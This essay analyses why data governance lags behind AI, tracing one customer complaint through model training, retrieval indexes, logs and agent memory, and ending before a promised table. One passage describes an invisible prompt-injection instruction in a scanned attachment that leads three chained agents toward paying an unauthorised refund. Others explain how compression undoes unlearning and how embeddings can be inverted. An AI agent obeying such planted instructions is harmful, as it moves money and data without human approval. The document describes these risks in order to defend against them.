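# Why the governance of data used by AI lags behind the technology

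## What data governance is and how AI systems use data

Data governance is the set of roles, rules and checks by which an organisation decides who may use which data, for what, and for how long. Organisations developed most of these arrangements for records in databases. AI systems use the same records in ways these arrangements often don't cover. A model can learn from a record, repeat it in an answer to someone else, or act on it. The governance gap is the difference between how an organisation's AI uses data and what the organisation's data governance covers.

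*Designing Data Governance* distinguishes governance from the daily management of data. Governance determines which decisions an organisation has to make and who makes them, while management means making those decisions and carrying them out. For example, deciding who sets the standards for data quality is governance, and choosing the actual measures of quality is management.

Data governance became a concern of senior executives fairly recently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a first phase, from the 1990s to about 2005, when governance meant little more than database permissions inside the IT department. Stricter privacy and financial rules then made it a matter of legal compliance. The paper cites surveys by the consultancy NewVantage Partners in which the share of large firms with a chief data officer rose from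 12% in 2012 to 67.9% in 2018.

### One complaint, from arrival to deletion

Suppose a customer writes to her electricity company to say that her bill is wrong, and mentions that she has fallen behind on payments because of an illness. The company opens a complaint record in its database, which holds her name, account number and letter, the staff's notes, and eventually the outcome.

That record should have an owner, a senior person responsible for it, here probably the head of customer service. The *Data asset management policy in government* requires British government departments to name an owner for every data asset they identify. The record should also have a permitted purpose. Staff may use it to resolve the complaint, and perhaps to count complaints for the energy regulator, but not to decide which customers get a sales call. Finally, the record should have an access list. Complaint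 handlers can read and change the record, billing staff can only read it, and the marketing department can do neither. Access control is the set of technical rules that enforce such a list by specifying which people or programs can read or change which data.

Finally, an organisation needs to decide when to stop keeping a record. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), states in its guidance that it expects organisations to keep a retention schedule, which sets out how long they keep each category of personal information, why, and what they do with it afterwards. Each entry in the ICO's own published schedule, its *Retention and Disposal Policy* (April 2026 version), gives the event that starts the retention period, the length of the period, and the action to take when it ends. For a data protection complaint, the period starts when the case is closed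 and lasts two years, after which the file is to be destroyed, with no further approval needed.

A legal hold suspends destruction while a court case or public inquiry needs the material, and staff consider files on precedent-setting cases for transfer to the National Archives. Otherwise, every copy must be destroyed, digital and paper, because the policy does not count information as completely destroyed while any copy survives. That standard is demanding even for an ordinary database with backups.

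### The people responsible

Several people share the work on such a record. The UK government's *Data ownership model* (2026), guidance for public bodies, divides it in a fairly typical way. The data owner approves changes, limits access and ensures that a retention schedule exists, but does not need to know the data in detail. Data stewards have that detailed knowledge and manage access, archiving and deletion day to day. Custodians are the technical staff who maintain the system and implement the owner's access rules in it.

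A chief data officer sets data strategy and policy for the whole organisation. In the British model, this person has to protect the data and get value from it. The security chief, usually called the chief information security officer, is responsible for securing electronic information and advises the board on technology.

*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires public bodies to appoint a data protection officer, along with companies whose core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer advises, monitors compliance and deals with the regulator. The post has unusual legal protection, because the employer may not tell the officer how to do those tasks or dismiss the officer for doing them. But the officer can only advise the company,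 which decides whether a complaint goes into an AI system.

Legal counsel interprets the law and negotiates contracts, including those with software suppliers. Internal audit checks afterwards whether others followed the rules, and normally reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines. These roles overlap even without AI, and the British government says it published its model partly because there was no shared understanding of roles.

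### Controllers, processors and impact assessments

European data protection law also assigns roles to whole organisations. A controller decides why and how personal data are used. A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions. The electricity company is the controller of the complaint record, and a cloud firm that hosts its database is a processor.

The GDPR requires a binding written contract between the controller and the processor. The processor may act only on documented instructions, needs authorisation before it brings in another processor, and must delete or return the data at the end of the service, as the controller chooses. A processor that decides for itself what to use the data for counts as a controller for that use. So if a supplier of AI software trained its own product on the company's complaints without instructions, it would take on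 a controller's duties and probably breach its contract.

An impact assessment is a written study of how a planned use of personal data could affect people and how to limit those effects. The controller must complete one before starting any use that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and the regulation singles out new technologies as a reason to expect such risk. In the assessment, the controller must describe the planned use and its purposes, judge whether the use is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures against them. If the risk would be high without those measures, the controller must consult the regulator before starting. The controller must also review whether practice still matches the assessment, at least when the risk changes. Connecting an AI assistant to a database of complaints, some of which mention illness, could easily change the risk.

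Two kinds of list support data governance. Most controllers must keep a record of what they do with personal data, covering purposes, recipients and, where possible, time limits for erasure. An AI register, which is newer, lists the AI systems an organisation runs, with their purposes, data and responsible people. An organisation that does not know which systems it runs will struggle to identify the data they use. After examining the Australian Taxation Office, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) told all government bodies that a central inventory of AI systems matters for transparency, oversight and accountability.

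### How AI systems take in data

**Training.** A language model is a very large set of numbers, and training sets their values. Software feeds the model large amounts of text, compares its predictions of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each error. If the text includes the customer's complaint, training on it slightly changes many of the numbers. The finished model doesn't store her complaint as a separate record, so nobody can find and delete it like a database entry. A model can still sometimes reproduce passages from its training text.

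**Fine-tuning.** Few companies train a large model from scratch. They can instead fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, often their own. The electricity company might use thousands of old complaints and its replies to them, so that the model drafts letters in the company's style. Each record leaves the same kind of trace in the model as in the original training, but the company chose these records itself, so it can know exactly whose complaints were used if it kept a record of them.

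**Retrieval** does not change the model's numbers. It gives the model passages from the organisation's documents when it answers a question. In a common design, software first cuts the documents into passages and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee asks a question, the software finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the question and adds them to the text that the model receives. The original complaint stays in the database, where the company can still delete it. But the search index may now hold a second copy, and Darapaneni and colleagues point out that an embedding can leak the meaning of a text without storing the text. If the index does not apply the old access list, employees may also see passages from documents they are not allowed to open.

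**Prompts and logs.** A prompt is the text a user gives to a model. An employee who pastes the complaint into a chatbot and asks for a summary creates a new copy of it, which the employer or the supplier may store in a log along with the answer. Either may later use the prompt and answer for fine-tuning.

The ICO's retention schedule has separate entries for such material. The ICO keeps prompts to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the responses, for seven days, under an entry it added in March 2025. It keeps transcripts from its chatbot for 12 months, and the complaint file until two years after the case closes. The same few sentences from a member of the public could therefore be kept for three different periods, depending on where they are stored. This is workable only because someone noticed the new copies and wrote a rule for each.

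**Agents.** An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools, accounts and stored memory. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), summarising the ICO's January 2026 report, describes agents as language systems that adapt their decisions and work on open-ended tasks with limited human direction. For the electricity company, an agent might read the complaint, look up the meter readings, pay a refund, email the customer and store a note that she has been ill. The refund and the email create new records. The note, which no person decided to store, may persist for years because, as Darapaneni and colleagues observe, most organisations have no retention rule for what an AI system stores in memory.

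The ICO's report lists further risks that an ordinary access list was not designed to handle, including purposes so broad that they permit almost anything and connections to databases that the task does not require. Organisations are still responsible for the agents they deploy.

### Three things called lag

People who complain that governance lags behind AI can mean quite different things, and they often slide from one to another.

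Sometimes they mean that law lags behind technology. The usual example is the European Union's AI Act. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, and the Council and Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, the class that includes large language models. The act was published in July 2024, legislators amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that regulation generally targets the AI that existed when officials drafted it. American bank supervisors took a different approach. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out that their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk leaves out generative AI and agents but still holds each bank responsible for governing them.

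The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that member states had agreed a negotiating position on changes to data protection law. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and streamline the rules for AI training, and that the final text has yet to be negotiated. In the meantime, the GDPR still applies, and it has covered the complaint record since May 2018, whatever software processes it.

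In a second sense, governance lags when an organisation's policy is behind its own use of AI. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, describes a services company that was rushing to write its policies after nearly everyone there had adopted the technology, and a bank that already required human involvement in every AI system. It suggests that they differ because regulated industries inherit rules from outside, while other firms have to invent them. A handful of interviews cannot show how common either case is. Generative AI makes it easy for use to get ahead of policy. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (2026) notes that individual employees can reach these tools directly, unlike traditional business software, and so use them without approval, which is usually called shadow AI.

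Practice can also lag behind policy, when a rule exists but people do not follow it. The Australian Taxation Office had both missing rules and rules that were not followed. In May 2024 it was running 43 of its own AI models without specific policies for designing, developing and deploying them, the ANAO found, although some general policies were relevant. It did have a data ethics framework that covered AI, but in August 2024, 74% of the models in production lacked the completed assessment that the framework required. Writing a new policy would help with the missing rules but not with the missing assessments, which the framework already required.

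The governance gap consists of late policies and neglected ones. Late law is a separate matter, though it may be one of the causes.

### Four explanations

There are four main explanations of why the gap opens and stays open:

- Existing policies assume a stable record with a known place and owner, and do not fit models that learn from data, draw inferences from it and act on it.
- Responsibility for data and AI is divided among so many people that each can reasonably think the decision belongs to someone else.
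- Organisations know what their duties are and postpone them, because early use of AI brings rewards and delay in governing it rarely costs much.
- The law itself holds organisations back, because its rules arrive late, overlap, or change while people are still preparing to follow them.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same company, but they call for different remedies. If old policies do not fit, organisations need new rules and technical controls, and even a diligent company with clear lines of responsibility will fail without them. If responsibility is too divided, one person needs the authority to stop a project. If organisations are postponing their duties, inspections and penalties are needed, since an organisation that ignores its present rules will probably ignore better ones. If the law is the obstacle, most of the work falls to legislators and regulators,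 and companies will probably catch up once the rules are clear and stable.

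## The view that old policies do not fit new kinds of model

The view that policies written for stored records cannot govern AI models grew out of an older argument, which was mainly that law changes more slowly than technology.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know more, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Collingridge also proposed remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected his remedies.

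The remedies apply quite directly to data. If a company lets an AI system search its complaints, it can remove one of them later, but training a model on them is much harder to reverse.

The pacing problem is the related idea that legal institutions are structurally unable to keep up with technological change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which cites Marchant and colleagues (2011) and Moses (2007) for the term, argues that the pacing problem worsens Collingridge's dilemma. Policymakers have to act while they are still unsure what the technology can do, and their institutions are slow to act even once they do know.

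Both ideas concern law. A company can change its own policy without a parliament, so it should be quicker, but it still has to notice a new use of data and agree on a response. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), on AI in robots and other machines, proposes measuring these delays separately, as the time before anyone reports a change and the time an institution then takes to respond. It acknowledges that evidence about such robots is still limited. The electricity company could likewise measure how long its data protection officer takes to learn that staff paste complaints into a chatbot, and how long the company then takes to make a rule.

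*The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* also finds that the technology is changing faster than the organisations and rules around it, and describes a "governance vacuum" over privacy, accountability and intellectual property. It draws on 28 papers, all reviews or research agendas, so it is better evidence of what scholars think than of how far behind any organisation is.

### The average age of a policy

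Suppose an organisation takes L months to write a policy and brings a new version into force every T months. The drafters describe the organisation's use of AI as it is when they start writing. That description is L months old when the policy takes effect and L + T months old when the next version replaces it. With an ordinary review cycle, the version in force is therefore on average L + T/2 months behind.

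If a policy takes six months to draft and is reviewed yearly, its description is six months old when the policy takes effect and 18 months old when it is replaced, an average of 12 months. A project that started one month after drafting began would have to wait 17 months for a policy that took account of it.

Shortening the drafting from six months to three would lower the average to nine months. Halving the review interval to six months would do the same, so cutting one month from drafting lowers the average as much as cutting two months from the review interval. Even constant review cannot bring the average below the drafting time, L.

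The calculation may overstate the delay because it assumes that drafters learn nothing after their first day, that every revision takes as long as the first version, and that nobody issues interim guidance. It also assumes, optimistically, that work on each new version begins early enough to finish on schedule. If the drafters start only when the 12 months are up, each version stays in force for 18 months and the average delay rises to 15 months.

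However, a delay in updating a policy matters only where the policy's content depends on the technology. A list of approved chatbots can be out of date within months, but a rule that only complaint handlers may change complaints could still be good in ten years.

### Governing inference, memory and action

Darapaneni and colleagues make the newer claim that even a recently revised policy would fail if its drafters had stored records in mind. Ordinary controls apply to a record from its creation to its disposal, which works only if the record stays fixed. They list four ways in which AI systems depart from this. The systems produce information that nobody collected, such as a guess about a customer's health. They can answer the same question differently each time, and the answers reflect their sources without necessarily copying them. They keep information between uses. Their output can also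 lead to an action, such as a payment, whose results become new data.

The book therefore treats an agent's authority as four sets of permissions: which data it may access, what it may infer, which tools it may use and what actions it may take. Access control covers only the first. For example, a credit model that scores an applicant may read the same data as an agent that rejects the applicant and files the refusal, but the agent has far more power over the person.

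Darapaneni and colleagues present these categories as their own synthesis and support them mostly with argument and worked examples. A better test is to follow the customer's complaint through each part of an AI system and check whether the ordinary rules still work there.

### The complaint in a model's weights

If the electricity company fine-tunes a model on old complaints, the customer's letter leaves a trace in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The trace has no particular location. The company collected the letter to resolve a complaint, but now uses it to draft letters to other people. The old access list can't protect what the model has memorised, because anyone who can put questions to the model can reach it. The head of customer service owned the record, but the model probably belongs to a technical team.

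A model can learn to predict most text from general patterns. An email address often follows no pattern, so the model can predict it reliably only by memorising it. How much a model memorises also depends on repetition, because each repeat of a passage in the training data strengthens the model's memory of it.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured this effect. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning set, each between one and 50 times, and trained four small models on it. They then prompted each model with the words that came before an address or number and checked whether it produced the rest. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 16.4% of the items that appeared five times in the set, 64.4% of those that appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. Google's Gemma-3-1B reproduced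 almost none of the items that appeared ten times, but 61.7% of those that appeared 50 times.

An ordinary data policy sorts records by how sensitive they are, so it would treat all of these cases alike, even though the risk ranged from almost nothing to near certainty depending on the model and the number of repetitions. A complaint could easily be repeated ten times, because each reply in a long email exchange often quotes all the earlier messages.

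Results can differ with real records. For *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital to write follow-up plans, a task for which patients' names were irrelevant. When the researchers supplied the text before a name, the smallest Llama model reproduced one correct name, the same number as before fine-tuning. When they also supplied the name's first letter, fine-tuning raised the number of correct answers from 25 to 91, but the number of different names among them stayed at 15. Repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in how often a name appeared in the output.

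The two studies probably conflict because their models had different tasks. Noor and colleagues trained their models to produce email addresses and phone numbers, while the Munich models' task did not require names. Szep and colleagues suspect that how useful information is to the task matters more than how often it appears. A model that drafts replies to customers is closer to Noor and colleagues' models if the company leaves names and account details in the example letters.

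Both studies leave some doubt about larger models. Noor and colleagues tested only models with one to two billion weights, which is very small by current standards. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that memorisation increases with model size, and that people could reconstruct certain copyrighted books almost completely from openly available models. In the hospital study, larger models produced more of the names before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number.

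One technical defence is differentially private training, which limits how far any one example can change the model and adds random noise to the changes. Noor and colleagues recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts on models trained this way. However, some of the models became much less accurate. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%, and Gemma-2's from 87% to 74%. Choosing between privacy and accuracy is a governance decision, but few data owners would know that anyone was making it.

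### Why deletion does not reach the weights

Suppose the customer asks the company to delete her complaint, and it does. The fine-tuned model does not change, because its weights have already been calculated. An average in a printed report also stays the same after someone shreds one of the bills behind it, but someone could correct the average by subtracting that bill. In training, every adjustment to the weights depends on earlier adjustments, so nobody can work out exactly what her complaint contributed and remove it.

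Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove from a model the influence of some of its training data without training the whole model again. Under the strict definition in *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), unlearning succeeds if the changed model is statistically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data without the part to be forgotten. Large models can rarely meet that standard, so most researchers accept an approximate version, in which the difference between the two models stays within a chosen tolerance.

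Many methods called unlearning aim to change a model's output rather than remove the influence of the data. Some make a certain answer less likely or train the model to refuse, and others filter the output without changing the weights. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on mathematical solutions that its developer had no right to use. The model might stop reproducing those solutions but keep the skill it gained from them. A company that bought such a method could truthfully tell a customer that its model no longer mentions her, but not that it had deleted her data from the model.

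Several experiments show how much can remain in a model after unlearning. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, started with a model that predicted a set of texts with 78.9% accuracy. One unlearning method reduced this to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. After brief further training on the same texts, accuracy returned to about 77%. This was a worst case, because such retraining requires already having the texts, and unrelated data restored the model more slowly. Still, if the method had erased the texts, its effect should not have been so easy to undo. They also found one case of forgetting that seemed permanent and did little other damage, but they describe that result as exceptionally hard to achieve.

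Compressing a model, a routine step before use, can undo unlearning. Companies often do this by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values, or just 16 values if each weight is stored in four bits. Unlearning usually changes each weight only a little. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) puts typical changes in an eight-billion-weight model at about one millionth, against a rounding step of about 0.00084, more than 800 times larger. Most weights therefore round to the value they would have had without unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that compression brought back over 80% of the forgotten knowledge in some settings. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven methods and found that models that had passed a deletion check at full precision recovered forgotten content after four-bit compression. Eight-bit compression did not have this effect.

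Newer unlearning methods do better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) proposes one such method. With it, four-bit compression raised a score for word-for-word memorisation of news articles by 4.69 points, but only to 5.79, and hardly changed the score for books. The score comes from a benchmark called MUSE and measures how closely the output resembles the original text. Yoon and colleagues point out that a low score of this kind does not show that the model matches one trained without the text.

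So compression may be a temporary problem. For now, though, a company could test its model and confirm the deletion to the customer, and an engineer could then reverse the deletion by making the model smaller. A retention schedule written for databases would give the engineer no reason to connect compression with deletion.

If the company fine-tuned the model itself, it has the more reliable option of going back to the original model and repeating the fine-tuning without her complaint. This is far cheaper than training a large model from the beginning, but the company needs to have kept the original model and a list of the records it fine-tuned on.

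### The complaint in a search index

Retrieval avoids most of these difficulties because the complaint stays outside the model. Its weak point is the index, which holds passages of the complaint and their embeddings.

Darapaneni and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which researchers recovered most of the original text from embeddings, which people might take for anonymous data because they are only lists of numbers. An attacker can guess a text, compute its embedding, compare that with the stolen one, and revise the guess until the two are close. Anyone who can read the index can therefore read much of the complaint, so the company should protect the index as carefully as the letters. Yet the book reports that early versions of several products for storing embeddings did not require a login.

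Permissions can disappear because they are attached to the file in the system that stores it. The software that builds the index typically runs under an account that can read everything, and it copies the text of each passage without the list of people allowed to see it. An employee in marketing who could never open the complaint can then ask the assistant which customers have been ill and receive an answer that quotes it. Filters that screen for harmful or suspicious text would probably let the answer through, because the text is not unusual, even though the employee isn't allowed to see it.

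Darapaneni and colleagues compare three fixes. The company can store permissions with every passage and check them during each search, but must then update many passages whenever the rules change. It can build a separate index for each group of employees, which gives the strongest protection but creates many duplicates. Or it can search everything and discard forbidden passages before they reach the model. This is the easiest to build, but a single faulty filter would expose the complaint. They therefore consider it insufficient on its own for regulated data.

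Deletion is possible here, but the company has to trace and remove the letter, every passage cut from it, their embeddings, and any stored answer or summary that drew on them. That requires a record of which passages relate to which customer, and according to the book most organisations do not keep one. Restricting the data to a particular purpose is also a problem, since a general assistant will use the complaint to answer whatever question an employee asks.

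### The complaint in logs, memory and actions

A single answer from the assistant can leave copies in the chat history, the log and, in some systems, a semantic cache. The cache saves money by storing earlier questions and answers. When another employee asks something similar, it returns the old answer without running the model again. If an answer given to a complaint handler mentions the customer's illness, the cache could return it to someone in billing, and could keep doing so after the company has deleted the complaint.

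Darapaneni and colleagues count eight places where such a system may keep information, and propose a separate rule for each. In their worked example, an insurer keeps chat histories for 30 days and cached answers for seven days, or until the underlying documents change. The supplier may also keep its own short-lived cache, which the insurer cannot inspect and can control only by contract. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest treating an output as a record once someone stores it, sends it to a person who did not request it, or relies on it for a decision.

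To find out why an assistant gave a wrong answer, an investigator needs to know which documents it used and which instructions applied. But logging every exchange in full creates a large new collection of personal data. The book's compromise is to log which passages the system retrieved without copying their text, and to keep the full content only for outputs that became records and for requests that needed review or were refused.

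An agent's memory holds the agent's own conclusions as well as copies of data. After handling the complaint, an agent might note that the customer "is ill", which she wrote herself, and that she "will probably miss the next payment", which the agent inferred. Darapaneni and colleagues propose that the agent keep only facts that the person stated and record the source of every note. Without a recorded source, an employee who reads the notes a year later cannot tell what the customer wrote from what the agent guessed.

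Agents can also combine data that people were allowed to use separately. Suppose the agent is allowed to read complaints, payment records and meter readings because its work requires all three. The complaint mentions an illness, the payment record shows a debt, and the meter shows that someone is at home all day. Together they describe a sick person who cannot pay and rarely goes out, though the customer never told anyone at the company all of this. Access control does not prevent this, because it checks each request separately and each request is legitimate. An employee could make the same connection, but would be unlikely to do so for every customer.

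Agents' actions raise a similar difficulty. The book describes an imaginary government office in India where three agents handle citizens' grievances. A scanned attachment contains an instruction to refund 5,000 rupees, written in text that is invisible to people but readable by the software. The first agent summarises the attachment, the second drafts a decision based on the summary, and the third has permission to pay refunds. No agent exceeds its permissions, yet the office is about to pay money because of a sentence that no official has read. Darapaneni and colleagues would require that authority never grows as one agent hands a task to another, and that something other than the agent checks every action before it happens.

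The table shows what happens to the complaint in each place. The row on a supplier's training applies only if the company passes its complaints on or lets the supplier reuse them.

| Where the complaint is | Location | Purpose | Access | Deletion | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | One known system and its backups | Resolving and counting complaints | Named roles | On the date in the retention schedule | Head of customer service |
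| Supplier's training | Spread through the weights of a model elsewhere | Anything the model's users want | Anyone who can use the model | Retraining, which only the supplier can do | The supplier |
| Fine-tuned model | Spread through weights that the company controls | Drafting letters to other people | Anyone who can use the model | Repeating the fine-tuning without the complaint | Unclear, perhaps a technical team |
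| Retrieval index | Copied passages and their embeddings | Answering any question from staff | Everyone who can search, unless engineers carry over the permissions | Possible if the company can trace each passage | Often the team that runs the index |
| Prompt logs and caches | Systems of the company and its suppliers | Finding faults, saving money, perhaps later training | Engineers, and employees who ask similar questions | Possible in the company's systems, by contract elsewhere | Often nobody in particular |
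| Agent's memory and actions | Notes, emails and new records | Any later task | The agent, during any task | Possible for labelled notes, but nobody can unsend an email | Often nobody, since no person chose to create the notes |

### The objection that good rules are technology-neutral

Several rows of the table describe plain breaches of the old rules, even though the table makes those rules look inadequate. Limits on purpose, access and retention apply whether or not the data is in a database. For example, a rule that staff may use complaints only to resolve them applies equally to a spreadsheet, a chatbot and an agent.

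Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a similar argument about American law. Dickinson thinks general rules on contracts, fraud and harm can deal with new technology and rarely need changing. Legislators who write special rules for a new technology have to guess how it will develop, and changing the rules is so slow that they stay in force after the guesses have turned out wrong. Dickinson is writing about courts and legislatures, so the argument only partly applies to companies, which can rewrite a bad policy in an afternoon and have no judges to work out how a general rule applies to a new case. But the policy-age calculation shows a similar pattern, in which a list of products goes out of date quickly and a limit on what data may be used for hardly does.

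Some experimental evidence supports relying on ordinary rules. *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model decides whether to approve employees' requests for data. The model sees the organisation's policies and descriptions of the data, but not the data itself. On its own, it chose correctly in 10 of 14 test cases. Of five requests that it should have refused, it approved three with conditions, including one with no clear purpose and one to share data with an outside firm without an agreement. The researchers then added fixed rules, such as refusing any request that has no stated purpose or a retention period longer than the policy allows. With these rules, the system refused all five requests and got 13 of the 14 cases right.

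Fourteen cases are very few, and the system controls only who receives the complaint, not what a model memorises or an agent infers afterwards. Even so, Al Mandalawi and colleagues could base most of their fixed rules on familiar principles, though they needed software to apply them without exceptions.

An old policy, properly applied, would have prevented much of what the table describes. The permitted purposes and the contract would both have barred a supplier from training its own model on the complaints. The marketing employee could not have read the complaint through the assistant, because the access list still covers the information in the letter after it is copied into an index. The retention schedule would also have covered logs and caches, if someone had known they existed. The old rules for copies apply to embeddings too, once people know that embeddings can be turned back into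 text.

The old rules do give an answer on fine-tuning, though people who want the model will not like it. If staff may use complaints only to resolve and count them, then training a model to write letters is a new purpose, and the data owner should have refused or insisted on removing personal details first. If the retention rule requires the company to destroy every copy after two years, the company should not put complaints into a model from which it cannot remove them. Darapaneni and colleagues argue for new kinds of governance, but they reach much the same answer and forbid fine-tuning on personal data by default.

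The company could also make its fine-tuned model comply by rebuilding it from the original model every three months, using only complaints still within their retention period, and destroying the previous version. A deleted complaint would then influence the model for at most three more months. This would add to the cost of the model but would not require any advance in unlearning.

Some failures remain even if everyone applies the old policy well. Once a supplier has trained a large model on a complaint, it cannot remove the complaint at a reasonable cost, even if a deletion rule requires it. A data owner cannot learn from a sensitivity classification that one model will reveal an email address after ten repetitions and another will not, or that compression can undo a deletion. Purpose limits apply to an agent that combines data about an illness, a debt and a meter reading, but access control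 cannot enforce them because no single request breaks a rule. A hidden instruction can also pass through three agents even if each stays within the limits on what it may do.

The view is right for these cases, which mostly involve models that have already learned from the data and agents that draw conclusions and act on them. Organisations need new rules and new technical checks for both. For the more common assistant that searches documents and keeps logs, an organisation mainly needs someone who recognises that the index, the log and the cache are copies of the complaint, and who has enough authority over the engineers to make them handle all three as copies.

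## The view that responsibility is split among too many people

On this view, governance lags because nobody has both the knowledge to spot a problem with data and the authority to fix it. Inside an organisation, several people each make part of the decision about how AI may use a record. When the record is in a supplier's system, the company that collected it is still responsible for what happens to it, but only the supplier can see or change what the system does. The company also can't reorganise the supplier as it could its own staff.

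### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that people would stop answering for harm done by computer systems, partly because so many of them contribute to each system. She called this the problem of "many hands". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, describes four levels at which the problem arises. Nobody in a software company makes every decision about a product. Separate teams write its parts, often with code from outsiders. The product also depends on other companies' software. Finally, it depends on hardware, so an investigator may be unable to tell whether the program or the machine failed.

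We usually blame people for a harm if they caused it and were at fault. When many people are involved, the person whose action came just before the harm often did not make the important decision. Suppose a billing clerk at the electricity company asks an AI assistant an ordinary question and gets an answer that mentions a customer's illness. The clerk did nothing wrong. The engineer who built the index followed the project plan, and the manager who approved the plan assumed that someone had checked the permissions.

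Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning makes the problem worse. One group may choose the task and collect the data, another may train and compare models, and a third may monitor the deployed model. Many developers also start from a model that another company has trained, which many other people worked on. Even so, they think tracing a harm through these stages is a solvable technical problem.

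Nissenbaum was mostly concerned with blame after something has gone wrong, whereas the governance gap begins earlier, when nobody makes a rule for a new use of data. But people who don't expect to be held responsible for a decision have little reason to make it, and they may believe that a colleague already has.

Adding reviewers can make an error more likely to be missed if each relies on the others. Suppose a reviewer who knows that nobody else will look catches a missing access rule 90% of the time. If five people review the plan, each relying on the others, and each catches the error only 30% of the time, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, compared with 10% for the single reviewer. Each of the five would have to catch it about 37% of the time to match the single reviewer. This calculation treats their mistakes as independent, so it probably underestimates the group's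 chance of missing the error, since colleagues tend to overlook the same things. A company still needs its specialists, because they look for different problems, but it should make one specialist responsible for each check.

### How a decision gets lost inside a company

Suppose the electricity company buys an assistant that helps its staff answer customers. The vendor built the assistant on another firm's language model, and the assistant retrieves passages from the electricity company's help pages, procedures and old complaints.

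The head of customer service asks for the product, and legal counsel negotiates the contract. The security chief checks whether outsiders could break in, the data protection officer advises on the impact assessment, and the IT department connects the assistant to the files. They could all do their jobs properly without anyone deciding whether complaints that mention an illness belong in the index. The data protection officer might well raise the question but can't settle it, and the head of customer service, who could, may not know about it.

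Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, describes a similar division in a bank's lending system, where technology staff, compliance officers, lawyers, data managers and operational managers each control a part. Frimpong distinguishes the visible structures of governance, such as committees and policies, from the ability to change or stop a system. An ethics committee without a veto adds to these structures but gives nobody more control. Frimpong also argues that regulation divides authority further, but offers the theory as a hypothesis and does not test it.

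Divided authority long predates AI systems. Equifax, the credit bureau, had confused lines of authority before its 2017 data breach. AI probably makes the confusion more damaging, because one assistant can search files that belong to a dozen departments. Each department's old arrangements may have worked well enough while its files stayed in its own system.

### What a buyer cannot see

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) extends Nissenbaum's argument from people to organisations. In an algorithmic supply chain, data flows link several organisations, each of which controls part of what an AI system does. In one of the paper's examples, a firm sells universities software for supervising exams that relies on Amazon's facial recognition service. A student will complain about a false match to the university, which can't change the software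 or Amazon's service.

An organisation generally knows which firms it deals with, and perhaps which firms those deal with, but often nothing beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". It applies in the other direction too, since the developer of a model doesn't know all the ways customers will use it. An impact assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, so the researchers argue that in many cases no organisation can carry out a reliable one. Even a good assessment may go out of date when the supplier updates the model, and the customer may be unable to repeat the assessment.

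Unequal bargaining power makes this worse, because small customers usually depend on a large supplier far more than it depends on them, and so tend to accept its standard contract. In that contract, the supplier typically reserves the right to change or withdraw the service and disclaims responsibility for what happens when people use it. Nissenbaum made a similar complaint about software licences in the 1990s, but customers then usually received a copy of the program on a disk. An AI service generally runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier controls it long after the sale.

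Cobbe and colleagues support their case with reasoning and examples but do not measure how common these problems are. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have still documented relatively little about which organisations supply which others, so nobody can say with much confidence how long a typical chain is.

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) consider why a buyer might not know about a risk that began with a supplier. The supplier may keep the information confidential for commercial reasons or may not know of the risk, or the risk may appear only when products from different firms work together. They conclude that regulators hold users of AI liable for risks that users can neither understand nor control. Microsoft funded the research, although the study's main recommendation, that regulation should also cover suppliers, would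 give Microsoft more duties.

### Eight decisions about one assistant

The table lists eight decisions that someone has to make about the electricity company's assistant. The company is imaginary, and a better-run one would have fewer problems, but none of these arrangements would be strange at a real company.

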